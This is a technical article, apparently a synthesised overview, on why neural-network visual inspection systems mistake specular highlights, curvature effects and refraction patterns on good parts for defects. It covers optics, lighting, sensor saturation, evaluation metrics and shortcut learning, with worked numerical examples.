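# Spurious features in industrial vision: how neural networks mistake specular reflections and surface curvature for defects

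## Automated inspection and the three ways reflections cause false rejects

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to find faults in manufactured goods, such as scratches, dents, cracks, stains and misplaced components. Older systems measure fixed quantities, such as how far a component is from its proper place, and compare them with limits an engineer has set. Many newer ones use a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following hand-written rules. On shiny, curved or transparent goods, a characteristic error of these networks is to classify a lamp's reflection in a sound surface as a scratch or dent, so the factory throws away or re-checks a good part.

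Many papers show a single image of a false alarm on a bright spot and attribute the alarm to glare. Few vary the lighting while keeping the part fixed, which would isolate the cause.

### One part at an inspection station

Suppose a conveyor carries a chrome-plated door handle under a lamp, and a sensor triggers the camera. Most of the light that strikes the chrome is reflected specularly, which means it leaves the surface at the angle at which it arrived, as from a mirror. A matte surface reflects light diffusely, scattering it in all directions, so its brightness hardly depends on the viewpoint. Where a specular reflection of the lamp reaches the lens, the image contains a bright region called a highlight.

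A computer then crops and resizes the picture and feeds it to the network, which outputs either one number for the whole image or a map with one number per pixel. *MIAD* (2022), which introduces a dataset of maintenance-inspection images, uses the highest value in the map as the image's score. Under that rule, a highlight a few pixels wide can cause an otherwise flawless handle to be rejected.

In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold. If the score is higher, an air jet or a mechanical pusher takes the handle off the line. Training determines the score, but people at the factory can change the threshold without changing the network. *MIAD* sets the threshold so that 1% of the good test images score above it.

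A false reject is a good part that the inspection station reports as defective. It is also called overkill in factories, and circuit-board engineers call it a false call. A missed defect, or escape, is a defective part that the station passes.

In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) describe how circuit boards are usually inspected. An optical machine checks the soldering and sends suspect boards to a manual station, where an operator finds many of them sound. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) uses records from one such line, in which two human operators also labelled every pin that the machine flagged. A factory can use such records to count its false rejects, but they omit the boards that passed, so missed defects go unnoticed until a later test or a customer finds them.

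### Two kinds of model

A defect classifier is a network trained on labelled images of good and defective parts. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, and the network can use any image property that separates the two groups. An anomaly detector needs only images of good parts, from which it builds a model of how they look. It then gives each new image an anomaly score that rises the more the image differs from that model. The literature often calls such detectors "unsupervised", but Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues prefer "one-class" because someone still has to certify that the training parts are good (*Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, 2025, a comparison by the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel).

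Factories with few defective samples have good reason to choose an anomaly detector. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) note in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that defects are rare and varied. A new product may have no defective examples. Most recent research datasets contain four or five types of defect, according to Baitieva and colleagues, but a real product can have more than twenty, and a classifier trained on six of them may fail on the rest.

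It is less clear whether training without images of defects reduces accuracy. Baitieva and colleagues trained two models with 1,000 images of defective specimens of an electronic component, and the models ranked good and defective parts barely better than PatchCore, an anomaly detector that had used none of those images. Krassnig and Gruber (2025), in *ISP-AD*, got the opposite result on screen-printed plastic foil, photographed under a light that reflects directly into the camera. A classifier trained on synthetic defects and 146 real ones caught 97.3% of the defective image patches and flagged 0.2% of the good ones, whereas four anomaly detectors caught at most 55.4% and flagged between 1.7% and 5.1%. But the classifier was trained on about 100,000 good patches and the detectors on at most 500, so part of the gap may come from how much acceptable variation their training images included.

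An anomaly detector trained on too narrow a range of good parts will wrongly flag a good part that looks different from them. On a glossy surface, a small change in position is enough to change the image.

### Measuring the two errors

In this field, "positive" means defective. The false-positive rate is the share of good parts that the station rejects. The false-negative rate is the share of defective parts that it passes, and recall is the share that it catches. Precision is the share of rejected parts that are defective, which is the rate an operator at the re-check table sees all day.

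F1 combines the last two into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Papers often report F1 at the threshold that gives the highest score on the test images, but a factory has to set its threshold beforehand. Pfab and Rothering list choosing thresholds after the fact among the common weaknesses of research on circuit-board inspection.

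AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC needs no threshold because it covers every possible one, including many that no factory would use, so a system can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless in production. On the electronic component just mentioned, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 88.0%, but Baitieva and colleagues found that it passed only 16.5% of the good parts when the threshold was set to let 2% of the defective ones through.

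AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, measures how well a model outlines defects. For each defect region, one computes the fraction of its pixels that the model marks, then averages these fractions over all regions, so a hairline scratch counts as much as a large stain. Lowering the threshold for marking a pixel raises this overlap, but it also raises the false-positive rate, which is the share of good pixels that the model wrongly marks. AU-PRO is the average overlap as the false-positive rate runs from zero to a stated limit. *MIAD* and Baitieva and colleagues use a limit of 30%, while *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) uses a stricter limit of 5%, so its scores are not comparable with theirs.

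Some researchers compute AUROC over pixels instead. Almost all pixels show sound surface, so wrongly flagging a large patch of them as defective barely changes the false-positive rate. On one set of foil images, Krassnig and Gruber measured pixel-level AUROCs above 99% for two detectors whose per-region overlap was 28.3% and 13.0%.

### Why a low false-positive rate still fills the reject bin

Suppose a line makes 100,000 handles a day, of which 0.2% are defective. The station catches 95% of the defective handles and rejects 1% of the good ones.

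| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Good | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,188 | 98,812 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,188 handles in the bin, 190 are defective, which is 16%. The rest are good handles. The station rejects only 1% of good handles, but they outnumber defective ones by about 500 to 1. Accuracy hides this problem. The station classifies about 99.0% of the handles correctly, but a station that never rejected anything would classify about 99.8% correctly. The F1 score is 27%.

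Real production lines can be worse. In Pfab and Rothering's circuit-board data, the imbalance between false calls and true defects among the flagged items was 99%. Those alarms came from conventional measurements, and nothing in the data links them to glare, so they illustrate only the arithmetic. For the printed foil, Krassnig and Gruber report that the system avoided needless rejects when the false-positive rate was below 0.59% or 0.33%, depending on how they prepared the images. These rates apply to small patches, and one foil yields many patches.

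When five of every six handles in the bin are good, an operator can raise the threshold to reject fewer of them, but more defects will then get through. Suppose the false-positive rate falls to 0.1% and the share of defects caught falls to 80%. The bin now holds 160 defective handles and about 100 good ones, so there are far fewer to re-check, but 40 defective handles leave the factory each day instead of 10. Baitieva and colleagues report that in production a missed defect costs considerably more than a false reject, so the change may well lose money even though it looks like an improvement.

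Reflections make this trade-off especially poor. A highlight on chrome is often the strongest contrast in the picture, and its score can exceed that of a faint scratch. When it does, any threshold high enough to let the highlight through also lets the scratch through. The scores have to change, and how to change them depends on why the highlight scored high.

### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature is an image property that a model uses to judge a part even though the property does not make the part defective. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that is not relevant to the task. A shortcut arises when a model bases its output on such a correlation. The survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates, and both can occur at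 an inspection station. Dents bend the surface, so they tend to produce highlights. If engineers also photograph the defective handles on a workbench under a bright lamp and the good ones on the line, the difference in lighting will make highlights correlate with the label.

A shortcut is hard to catch because it passes the usual test. Engineers commonly split their images at random into a training set and a test set, so any coincidence in one also appears in the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use this to distinguish shortcuts from overfitting in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. An overfitted rule fails on the test images, while a shortcut fails only on data that differ systematically from both sets. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures that always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The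 network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned their location.

Such a rule is also called a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse answered 89% of questions correctly when it saw the questioner and 6% when it did not, because it was responding to tiny involuntary head movements. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. One classifier they studied recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner of the photograph, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the output from "car" to "horse". *The Clever Hans Effect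 in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found such reasoning, at least in some cases, in every anomaly detector it examined.

### Three routes to the same false reject

The chrome handle in the reject bin has no defect, but its image shows a bright streak. Three different sequences of events could have led to its rejection.

The first cause is a learned shortcut. If highlights appear mostly on defective handles in the training images, a defect classifier can learn to treat a highlight as evidence of a defect. It may then reject good handles with highlights and also pass scratched handles without them. The remedy is to change the training data or the training procedure, for instance by adding images of good handles with highlights and defective handles without them until highlights no longer predict the label.

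An unfamiliar highlight can cause a false reject even if the network has not learned to associate highlights with defects. An anomaly detector trained on good handles under one lamp may reject other good handles after somebody replaces the lamp, or when the handles arrive slightly rotated, because the highlight then falls where no training image had one. A lighting shift is a difference between the lighting in the training images and the lighting in use. The detector is working as intended when it responds to such differences, but these ones are harmless. Steadier lighting helps, as do training images that cover the range of lighting and handle positions on the production line.

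Krassnig and Gruber offer some evidence that reflections cause false rejects in this way. Under direct reflection, defect-free foil varied widely in appearance, and all four detectors made errors in the affected regions. Some of those errors counted as successes because the same patch contained a real defect elsewhere. The images also had badly masked borders, which can also cause false alarms, and no test separated the two causes.

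The remaining cause is an ambiguous image. A thin bright line on chrome can be a scratch or the reflected edge of the lamp, and the two can produce practically the same pixel values. Because a network must give equal inputs equal scores, no amount of training lets it tell them apart from that one picture. The station needs more information, such as a second picture with the lamp moved. Krassnig and Gruber needed three lighting set-ups to make all the defect types on their foil visible. This supports the point that one picture can lack the necessary information, although it concerns defects that don't show under a given light rather than reflections that look like defects.

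Only the learned shortcut is a shortcut in the strict sense. The detector that rejects an unfamiliar highlight was trained on images without defects, so no feature in its training set could have correlated with them. Its rule, "unlike the training images, therefore defective," does pass the ordinary test and fail under new conditions, so a loose reading of Geirhos and colleagues' definition could include it. In the ambiguous case, even a perfectly trained model would err.

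The distinction matters because a remedy for one cause of false rejects can do harm when the cause is different. If the network has learned to use bright lines as a shortcut for detecting defects, adding good handles with bright lines to the training set is sensible. But when a bright line in the image could equally be a scratch, adding those examples teaches the network to accept scratched handles.

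## How light, curvature and refraction make bright and dark regions on good parts

A flawless chrome handle does not look uniform in a photograph. Some of it is bright and some of it nearly black, and the pattern changes when the lamp, the camera or the handle moves. For an opaque part, the brightness of each point is roughly the sum of two terms:

brightness = diffuse term + specular term

For an ideal matte surface, which reflects light only diffusely,

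diffuse term = albedo × lamp strength × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the direction of the lamp and the surface normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at that point. The albedo is the fraction of the light that the material scatters back, so white paint has a high albedo and soot a low one. The camera's position does not appear in the formula, and small tilts matter little. If the light arrives at 30° to the normal, tilting the surface 2° further from the lamp dims it by about 2%.

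The specular term has to allow for some spread, because even polished metal is not a perfect mirror. Morgand, Tamaazousti and Bartoli (2021), in *A Multiple-View Geometric Model for Specularity Prediction on General Surfaces*, describe this spread with a simplified form of the Torrance-Sparrow model, in which the surface consists of microscopic mirrors that point in slightly different directions:

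specular term = K × exp(−(α/m)²)

Here α is the angle between the surface normal and the direction halfway between the lamp and the camera, m is the roughness expressed as an angle, and K is the peak brightness. When α equals m, the term is 37% of its peak, and at twice m it is below 2%. A 2° tilt can therefore take a polished surface with m = 1° from full brightness to almost none, while barely changing a matte surface.

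Most parts show both terms. Burke, Pak and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deflectometry for specular surfaces* that the specular term becomes more prominent as the surface gets smoother. The formula treats K as constant, which suits metals better than glass or varnish, because glass and varnish reflect much more strongly at grazing angles. It also ignores light that bounces between areas of the part.

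### Why a one-degree tilt matters

Tilting a mirror-like surface by an angle t turns the reflected ray by 2t. A ray that strikes the surface at an angle θ to the normal leaves at θ on the other side, so the incoming and outgoing rays are 2θ apart. If the surface tilts so that the normal turns away from the incoming ray by t, both angles grow to θ + t, and the rays are 2θ + 2t apart. The incoming ray has not moved, so the outgoing ray has turned by 2t.

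The same geometry works in reverse. If a line traced from a camera pixel to the part reflects onto the lamp, the pixel is bright. With the lamp 500 mm from the part, tilting the surface by 1° turns the reflected line by 2° and moves its end by 500 × tan 2° ≈ 17 mm, which can easily carry it past the lamp's edge. Doubling the distance to the lamp doubles the movement.

This sensitivity makes very shallow dents visible. A dent 4 mm across and 0.01 mm deep is only about a tenth as deep as a sheet of paper is thick. If its profile is a parabola, its steepest slope is 4 × 0.01/4 = 0.01, or roughly 0.6°, which moves the end of the line by 10 mm on a lamp 500 mm away. Car buyers use the same effect when they move their heads to watch reflections slide over a door panel. According to Burke and colleagues, an untrained person can detect a slope of around a thousandth of a radian, or 0.06°, this way.

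Reflection magnifies harmless variation in the same way. If a burr 0.5 mm high lifts one end of a flat 100 mm part, the part tilts by 0.3° and the reflected point moves by 5 mm, half as much as at the steepest point of the dent. A moulded cover whose surface undulates by 0.01 mm every few millimetres may be well within tolerance, but its reflections will bend and break up much as they do over a dent. Moving the lamp closer weakens the effects of dents and harmless variation equally. Reflections shift with the slope of the surface, and whether a given slope is a defect depends on the drawing and on what the customer will accept.

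### How curvature turns a lamp into a thin line

Curvature is how fast the normal turns along the surface. On a cylinder of radius R, moving a distance s around the circumference turns the normal by s/R, in radians (one radian is about 57°). Suppose the camera is far away and points almost straight at the surface, and the lamp spans an angle a when viewed from the part. The line from the camera turns twice as fast as the normal, so over the distance s it turns by 2s/R. It stays on the lamp until it has turned through a. Setting 2s/R equal to a gives the width of the highlight:

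highlight width ≈ R × a/2

On a cylinder with a radius of 20 mm, a lamp 10° wide (0.175 radians) produces a highlight 1.7 mm wide. If the lamp is a long tube parallel to the cylinder, the highlight is a straight bright line along the part, about as wide as a coarse scratch.

Highlights get narrower as the surface curves more tightly. On an edge rounded to a radius of 1 mm, the same lamp produces a line only 0.09 mm wide. Cano Buitrago, in *Design of a Vision System for Reflective Surfaces*, set out to find scratches and pits of 0.05 to 0.15 mm on polished belt buckles, so such a highlight falls within the size range of those defects. On a car panel with a radius of 2 m, the highlight is about 175 mm wide and looks like broad shading. In the limiting case of a flat mirror, all the normals are parallel, so under a distant camera and lamp the whole face is either bright or dark. Roughness widens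 the highlight and softens its edges in every case.

A convex part also reflects far more of its surroundings than a flat one. Across the visible half of a cylinder, the surface normal turns through 180°, so the camera's reflected lines of sight turn through 360° and reach nearly everything around the part in the plane of its cross-section. A factory window 2 m wide and 5 m away spans about 23°, enough to put a streak up to 4 mm wide on the 20 mm cylinder. Engineers lighting a flat sheet have to control what lies in one direction, but for a door handle they have to control almost the whole room or enclose the station.

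Morgand and colleagues, who wanted to add realistic virtual objects to video, tested how well curvature predicts a highlight's shape. They rendered 300 images in which a plane gradually bent into a cylinder, built a model of the highlight from the first six views and used it to predict the outline in later images. The average error was 2% when the model took the changing curvature into account. Their earlier method, which did not, had an average error of 6% that rose to 12% as the surface bent further. On an ellipsoid, whose curvature varies from place to place, the error was 2.4% with the new method and 20.2% with the earlier one. On real video of a metal model rocket, the earlier method already did well, with an error of 2.1% against 1.3% for the new one. The rocket is the fairer test because the rendered images follow the same kind of reflection model as the method.

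### How the highlight moves

A highlight forms where the normal points halfway between the lamp and the camera. If an engineer moves the lamp by an angle b around the part, this halfway direction turns by b/2. On the cylinder, the point whose normal has the new direction lies farther round by

highlight shift ≈ R × b/2

On a surface with radius of curvature R = 20 mm, moving the lamp by 10° shifts the highlight by its own width, 1.7 mm. A scratch stays in place on the metal, although it may brighten or fade as the light changes direction. Relighting tests for neural networks rely on this difference.

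When the cylinder rotates about its own axis, the highlight instead stays in the same place in the image, because the new surface under it has the same shape as the old, while a scratch moves with the metal. Few real parts are perfect cylinders, so when a handle arrives on the conveyor slightly rotated, its highlights usually both shift and change shape. The shift is large where the surface is nearly flat and small at tightly curved edges. A lamp that has slipped by 1° moves the streak on the 20 mm cylinder by 0.17 mm and the bright region on the 2 m panel by 17 mm.

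### Brushed and milled surfaces

Manufacturing leaves its own pattern of slopes on a part. In *SYNOSIS*, Fulir, Jeziorski and colleagues (2024) generate synthetic inspection images of aluminium and divide a surface into three scales. The macro scale is the shape of the whole part. The meso scale contains details that cover at least a handful of pixels. The micro scale contains everything too fine for the camera to resolve, which affects the image only by spreading the reflected light. In close-up inspection, they place both machining marks and defects at the meso scale, so a size filter that removes the marks would also remove many defects.

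Whether a groove appears as general roughness or as a separate line depends on the camera's resolution. A groove 0.01 mm wide contributes to general roughness when each pixel covers 0.05 mm, but becomes a visible line when each pixel covers 0.003 mm. Upgrading the camera to find smaller scratches can therefore fill the image with machining marks that the old camera blurred together.

Milling leaves ridges along the path of the tool, in parallel lines or in spirals. Fulir and colleagues represent them as a map of small changes in the surface normal, which are conspicuous because of the doubling rule. If the ridges tilt the surface by 1° to either side, the reflected line swings back and forth over 35 mm of a lamp 500 mm away. Near the lamp's edge, this swing can produce alternating bright and dark stripes, but where both ends of the swing land on the lamp, the same ridges may hardly show.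 A milled face can therefore look striped in one corner and smooth in another even though the tool cut it evenly. Sandblasting leaves no preferred direction and spreads the light more evenly, so the surface looks closer to matte.

Brushed metal has fine parallel grooves, and *Artificial Intelligence for Advanced Manufacturing Quality Control* (Saiz Álvaro, 2022) classes such surfaces as directional, alongside specular and diffuse ones. The surface normal barely changes along a groove but changes greatly across it, from one wall to the other. Each groove acts like a very narrow curved mirror, and together the grooves stretch a highlight at right angles to the brushing. On the base of a saucepan, for example, the grooves run in circles and the bright wedges run outward from the centre. Turning a flat brushed plate by 90° on the conveyor also turns its streak by 90°, even though the lamp and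 the quality of the plate haven't changed.

### Bright-field and dark-field lighting

Engineers position the lamp to make defects stand out, and its position determines whether a scratch looks dark or bright. In bright-field lighting, a sound surface reflects the lamp's light into the camera. In coaxial lighting, a common version, a half-mirror in front of the lens directs the light along the camera's axis, so a flat polished plate looks bright across the whole image. The walls of a scratch slope, so they reflect light away from the camera and the scratch appears as a dark line on a bright background.

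Dark-field lighting uses a lamp close to the plane of the surface, typically 15° to 30° above it in Cano Buitrago's account. The undamaged surface reflects this light away from the lens to the far side, so the plate looks black. Some walls of a scratch are angled to reflect the light up into the lens, so the scratch appears as a bright line on a dark background. The scratch has the same shape in both pictures.

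The doubling rule gives the slope a defect needs to show up under each kind of lighting. In dark-field lighting, light that arrives 20° above the surface makes an angle of 70° with the normal, so a small facet has to tilt by half of that, 35°, to reflect it straight up. Steep scratch walls and burrs can reach this tilt, but the shallow dent described earlier, with its slope of 0.6°, stays as dark as the metal around it. The same dent can appear under bright-field lighting if 1.2° is enough to turn the reflected line off the lamp. Cano Buitrago notes that a stain with no relief remains hidden in the dark field but shows as a dark spot under a coaxial lamp.

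Curved parts produce unwanted dark regions under coaxial lighting and unwanted bright ones under dark-field lighting. Under a coaxial lamp 10° wide, only a strip 1.7 mm wide on the 20 mm cylinder reflects light back to the camera, and the other 38 mm of its visible width is dark. Cano Buitrago's thesis describes the same effect on convex buckles, which have a hot spot in the centre and darken towards the edges. Under dark-field lighting, some strip of a rounded edge always lights up, because the edge contains every slope from 0° to 90°, including the required 35° tilt. Cano Buitrago warns that the edges of an engraved logo shine strongly under such a lamp, and that a ring-shaped lamp can appear as a crescent on a curved edge. These warnings come from a review of lighting methods, but they agree with the geometry.

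Surrounding a part with light reduces false features but does not remove them all. A dome lamp lights a buckle from nearly all directions, which evens out the highlights. But the camera is aimed through a hole in the dome, and a mirror-like part can reflect that hole as a dark spot. The even light can also hide a shallow scratch.

A single image can contain both bright-field and dark-field conditions. *Improved mathematical models of structured-light modulation analysis technique* (2020) computes how a fine line defect changes the light when bright and dark stripes illuminate the surface. The defect is darker than its surroundings in a bright stripe, brighter in a dark stripe, and almost invisible at medium brightness. An ordinary lamp produces the same conditions on a curved part, with bright-field lighting inside the highlight, dark-field lighting outside it, and a transition zone between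 them where a scratch may have no contrast.

### When the sensor runs out of range

Each pixel of a camera sensor can hold only a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, its value stays at the maximum, which is 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image, even if more light arrives. This is called saturation, and highlights easily cause it because they are reflections of a lamp, which is much brighter than the surfaces it illuminates.

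The difference in brightness between polished and matte areas depends on the lamp's angular width. Suppose a round lamp 10° across hangs directly above a part. A matte white area that scatters 80% of the light has a brightness of 0.8 × sin² 5° ≈ 0.6% of the lamp's. A polished area that reflects 60% of the light shows the lamp's image at 60% of its brightness, about a hundred times as bright as the matte area. If the exposure puts the white area at a grey level of 100, the highlight should be near 10,000 but is recorded as 255. Shortening the exposure until the highlight fits puts the white area at a level of 2 or 3, where noise hides most detail.

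Saturation erases defects inside the highlight. A scratch that removes half the light would reduce the level from 10,000 to 5,000, but the camera records both as 255. Saturation also enlarges the highlight and sharpens its outline. In the formula for the specular term, brightness falls to half its peak at α = 0.83m. If the peak is 40 times the sensor's limit, the image stays pure white out to α = 1.92m, more than twice as far. The resulting white patch has a hard edge and has lost most of the gradual fall-off that would have identified it as a reflection.

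Cameras with a larger range reduce the problem. Cano Buitrago recommends a 12-bit sensor, which distinguishes 4,096 levels, but adds that its small pixels hold less charge and that the exposure still has to keep highlights below the limit. With the highlight at 4,000, the white area in the example would have a value of about 40, which is usable only if the software keeps all 12 bits when preparing the image for the network.

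### Glass rods, tubes and vials

Light that passes through glass bends at each surface. This is refraction, and Snell's law gives the amount:

n₁ × sin θ₁ = n₂ × sin θ₂

The angles are measured from the normal on either side of the surface, and n is the refractive index, which is 1 for air and about 1.5 for common glass. Light that enters glass at a slant bends towards the normal, and light that leaves it bends away.

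Consider a solid glass rod of radius R between a distant camera and a backlight, a bright panel behind the part. Follow a line from the camera that meets the rod at a distance h from its axis. Its angle of incidence i satisfies sin i = h/R. Inside the glass the angle r satisfies sin r = h/(1.5R), so the line has turned towards the axis by i − r. It crosses the rod, meets the far side at the same angle r and turns by i − r again as it leaves. The total bend is

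bend = 2 × (i − r)

If the backlight covers 30° to each side of the straight-ahead direction, the line reaches it only while the bend is at most 30°.

| Distance from axis | Angle of incidence | Angle inside the glass | Total bend | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 R | 14.5° | 9.6° | 9.8° | bright |
| 0.50 R | 30.0° | 19.5° | 21.1° | bright |
| 0.65 R | 40.5° | 25.7° | 29.7° | just bright |
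| 0.80 R | 53.1° | 32.2° | 41.8° | dark |
| 0.95 R | 71.8° | 39.3° | 65.0° | dark |

Beyond about 0.65 R, the line of sight misses the panel and ends in the dark surroundings, so the outer third of each half of the rod looks black even though the glass has no defects. A panel that covers 60° to each side would move the start of the dark band out to 0.93 R.

Moving a panel of fixed size away from the glass reduces the angle it covers and widens the dark bands. An engineer interviewed for Vision Systems Design's *GigE cameras detect fluorescent-tube defects* reports the same trend. The edges of a glass tube are easier to find when the lamps are farther away and may disappear when the lamps are too close. The engineer attributes this to reflection within the tube, which also has an effect in hollow glass.

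An empty vial has two more surfaces than a solid rod, where light enters and leaves the air-filled bore. These bend the light back, nearly cancelling the bending at the outer surfaces over most of the width. If the wall is a tenth of the outer radius, the same calculation gives a bend of only about 5° at 0.65 R, in the opposite direction to the rod's. The bend exceeds 30° only between 0.89 R and 0.94 R. On a vial 20 mm in diameter, this produces a dark line a little under half a millimetre wide down each side, about a millimetre in from the edge. Closer to the edge, light reflects off the inside of the wall and can reach the panel again.

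Filling the vial with water widens the thin line on each side into a band 2 mm wide. Water has a refractive index of about 1.33, close enough to that of glass that the surfaces of the bore no longer cancel the bending at the outer surface. The vial then behaves more like a solid rod, and everything beyond 0.79 R is dark. The patterns of the empty and filled parts meet abruptly at the level of the liquid, and this junction moves if the fill is slightly low or high or if the vial leans. The calculation assumes perfectly round glass and ignores the gradual loss of light near the edges, so a real image would have softer boundaries.

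Images from pharmaceutical glass production lines confirm the dark edges. In *A pre-processing technique to decrease inspection time in glass tube production lines*, De Vitis, Foglia and Prete (2021) photographed backlit hollow tubes leaving the furnace and attributed the darker areas near the edges to the tubes' cylindrical shape. Two common defects are also dark: patches from impurities in the raw material, and long lines from air bubbles stretched by the machinery. A single brightness threshold failed because a defect in one area had the same pixel values as sound glass in another.

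The tubes also vibrate, rotate and vary in diameter along their length, and the lamp is not always centred on them, so the dark areas do not stay in one place. De Vitis and colleagues found that brightness along the tube dipped suddenly at a patch of impurity but varied gradually where the diameter was irregular. Their software also excludes the dark strips at the edges from the search. This avoids false alarms there, but other cameras have to cover those areas, and the system uses three around the tube.

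For an earlier system in the same kind of production, described in *An inspection system for pharmaceutical glass tubes*, Foglia, Prete and Zanda (2015) deliberately made the backlight strong enough to saturate every pixel without a defect, so small fluctuations in the lamp had no effect on the image. A faint defect therefore shows only if it blocks enough light to bring a pixel below its maximum. They could not simply subtract a picture of the normal shading, because the vibrating tube "acts as a sort of double lens" and the shading moves with it.

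Glass also reflects light from the front. *Using curvature to distinguish between surface reflections and vessel contents* (2015) describes a program that located liquids and solids inside laboratory glassware but sometimes mistook reflections on the glass for the contents. Adding an estimate of the vessel's curvature reduced the share of false recognitions from 27% to 12% for liquids and from 24% to 18% for solids. Recognition improved most for vessels such as vials and jars, and least for cups and beakers, whose curvature is uniform. Because the comparison changed one component of the program and kept the task the same, it is better evidence than a single picture of a false alarm. However, the program did not use a neural network or search for defects.

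### Why one image can have several explanations

A pixel records one brightness, but several unknown quantities contribute to it. In the formula for the specular term, a pixel at half the peak brightness could equally come from a clean surface tilted by 0.83m, a level surface under a lamp that has lost half its power, or a level surface with a stain that absorbs half the light. The tilt might be a dent or the intended shape of the part, the weak lamp is a maintenance problem, and the stain is a defect.

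Neighbouring pixels rule out many of these explanations. A weak lamp dims the whole image, and a stain often has a ragged outline. But even a complete image can leave the question open, and for matte surfaces there is a proof. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, consider a surface whose height at each point is f(x, y) and replace it with

new height = λ × f(x, y) + μx + νy

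The factor λ flattens or exaggerates the relief, and μ and ν tilt the whole surface. The brightness of a matte point is the product b·s, where b is the surface normal multiplied by the albedo and s gives the lamp's direction and strength. Changing the surface this way multiplies b by a matrix. Multiplying s by the inverse of that matrix's transpose cancels the change, so the product stays the same at every pixel. Belhumeur and colleagues show that the shadows match as well. A deep dent and a shallow one can therefore produce the same picture if the lamp is in a different place and the albedo varies across the surface in the right way.

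The result assumes that the lamp and camera are both distant. Under those conditions, taking more pictures does not resolve the ambiguity as long as the lamp's positions are unknown. A factory usually knows where its lamp is, which rules out most of these alternatives, but some ambiguity remains. According to the University of Toronto's *Shape from Shading* page, many different surfaces can produce the same image even when the direction of the light is fixed.

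Burke and colleagues point out that when a pixel shows a spot on a lamp reflected in a mirror-like surface, infinitely many combinations of surface position and tilt fit the observation. Suppose the camera points straight down and the spot lies 50 mm to one side of the camera's line. A surface 500 mm below the lamp produces this reflection if it tilts by 2.86°, and one 510 mm below does so at 2.80°. The error in tilt here is small, and knowing the height of the part to within a few millimetres nearly removes it. The ambiguity is more serious when nobody knows which lamp, window or neighbouring part the pixel reflects.

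Researchers in inverse rendering, who try to recover shape, material and lighting from photographs, face the same difficulty. *Spec-Gloss Surfels and Normal-Diffuse Priors for Relightable Glossy Objects* (2025) attributes it to the many combinations of material and lighting that can produce the same images. Methods in this field narrow the choice with assumptions, such as which materials are common or how lighting usually varies. *Under One Sun* (2026) criticises methods that return a single best answer when quite different answers are equally valid. A single defect score for a bright line has a similar weakness, because an operator cannot tell from it whether the image strongly supports a scratch or fits a scratch and a reflection equally well.

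Highlights are easier to interpret at an inspection station than in an arbitrary photograph because the part's intended shape is known and the lamp and camera are fixed. Given an accurate position for the part, a program could calculate where each highlight should appear and flag any bright line elsewhere as suspect. The remaining ambiguity comes from small departures from the plan, such as a slight rotation, a wavy but acceptable surface or a scratch that runs along the expected highlight. *Ambient-robust Inverse Rendering using Active RGB-NIR Imaging* (2026) notes that controlled changes of lighting reduce this ambiguity further. Photometric stereo and deflectometry apply this principle by using several images under known lights or patterns to measure the slope of the surface directly.

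## How a network turns a reflection into a defect score

A neural network receives an image as a grid of brightness values. Most inspection networks start by sliding small filters over this grid, and each filter multiplies neighbouring pixels by fixed weights and adds the results. A filter with the weights −1, 2 and −1 responds to thin bright lines. It outputs 60 for a scratch with grey levels of 100, 130 and 100, and 310 for a thin highlight that saturates the sensor, with levels of 100, 255 and 100. Later layers combine many such outputs into features, numbers that describe the texture or shape of a region.

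The highlight's response is five times as strong as the scratch's, but a strong response does not always produce a high defect score. A defect classifier learns from its training labels how the response should affect the score, while an anomaly detector bases the score on how far the response is from those that good parts produced.

### How a classifier learns that highlights mean defects

Suppose a factory trains a classifier on 1,000 images of defective handles, 900 of which contain a highlight, and 1,000 images of good handles, 100 of which do. The rule "a highlight means a defect" correctly classifies 900 images in each group, so its accuracy is 90%. Its accuracy will be about the same on test images from the same collection. If the handles on the production line then arrive at a different angle, and half of the good ones show a highlight, the rule will reject half of the good handles.

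A network can learn this rule and also learn to recognise scratches. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Suppose the network has a feature that responds to scratches in 700 of the defective images and 20 of the good ones. If highlights and scratch responses occur independently within each group, the lowest penalty comes from adding two terms:

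evidence for a defect = highlight term + scratch term

Each term is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a reading's frequency on defective parts to its frequency on good ones. A highlight contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and its absence contributes −2.20. A scratch response contributes ln(0.70/0.02) = 3.56, and its absence contributes ln(0.30/0.98) = −1.18.

| Highlight | Scratch response | Evidence | Probability of a defect | Decision |
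|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5.75 | 99.7% | reject |
| yes | no | 1.01 | 73% | reject |
| no | yes | 1.36 | 80% | reject |
| no | no | −3.38 | 3% | pass |

This classifier is correct on 92.6% of images like those in the training set, while one that uses only scratches is correct on 84%. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would therefore pick the classifier that relies on highlights. But when half of the good handles show a highlight, it rejects 51% of good handles, while the scratch-only classifier still rejects 2%.

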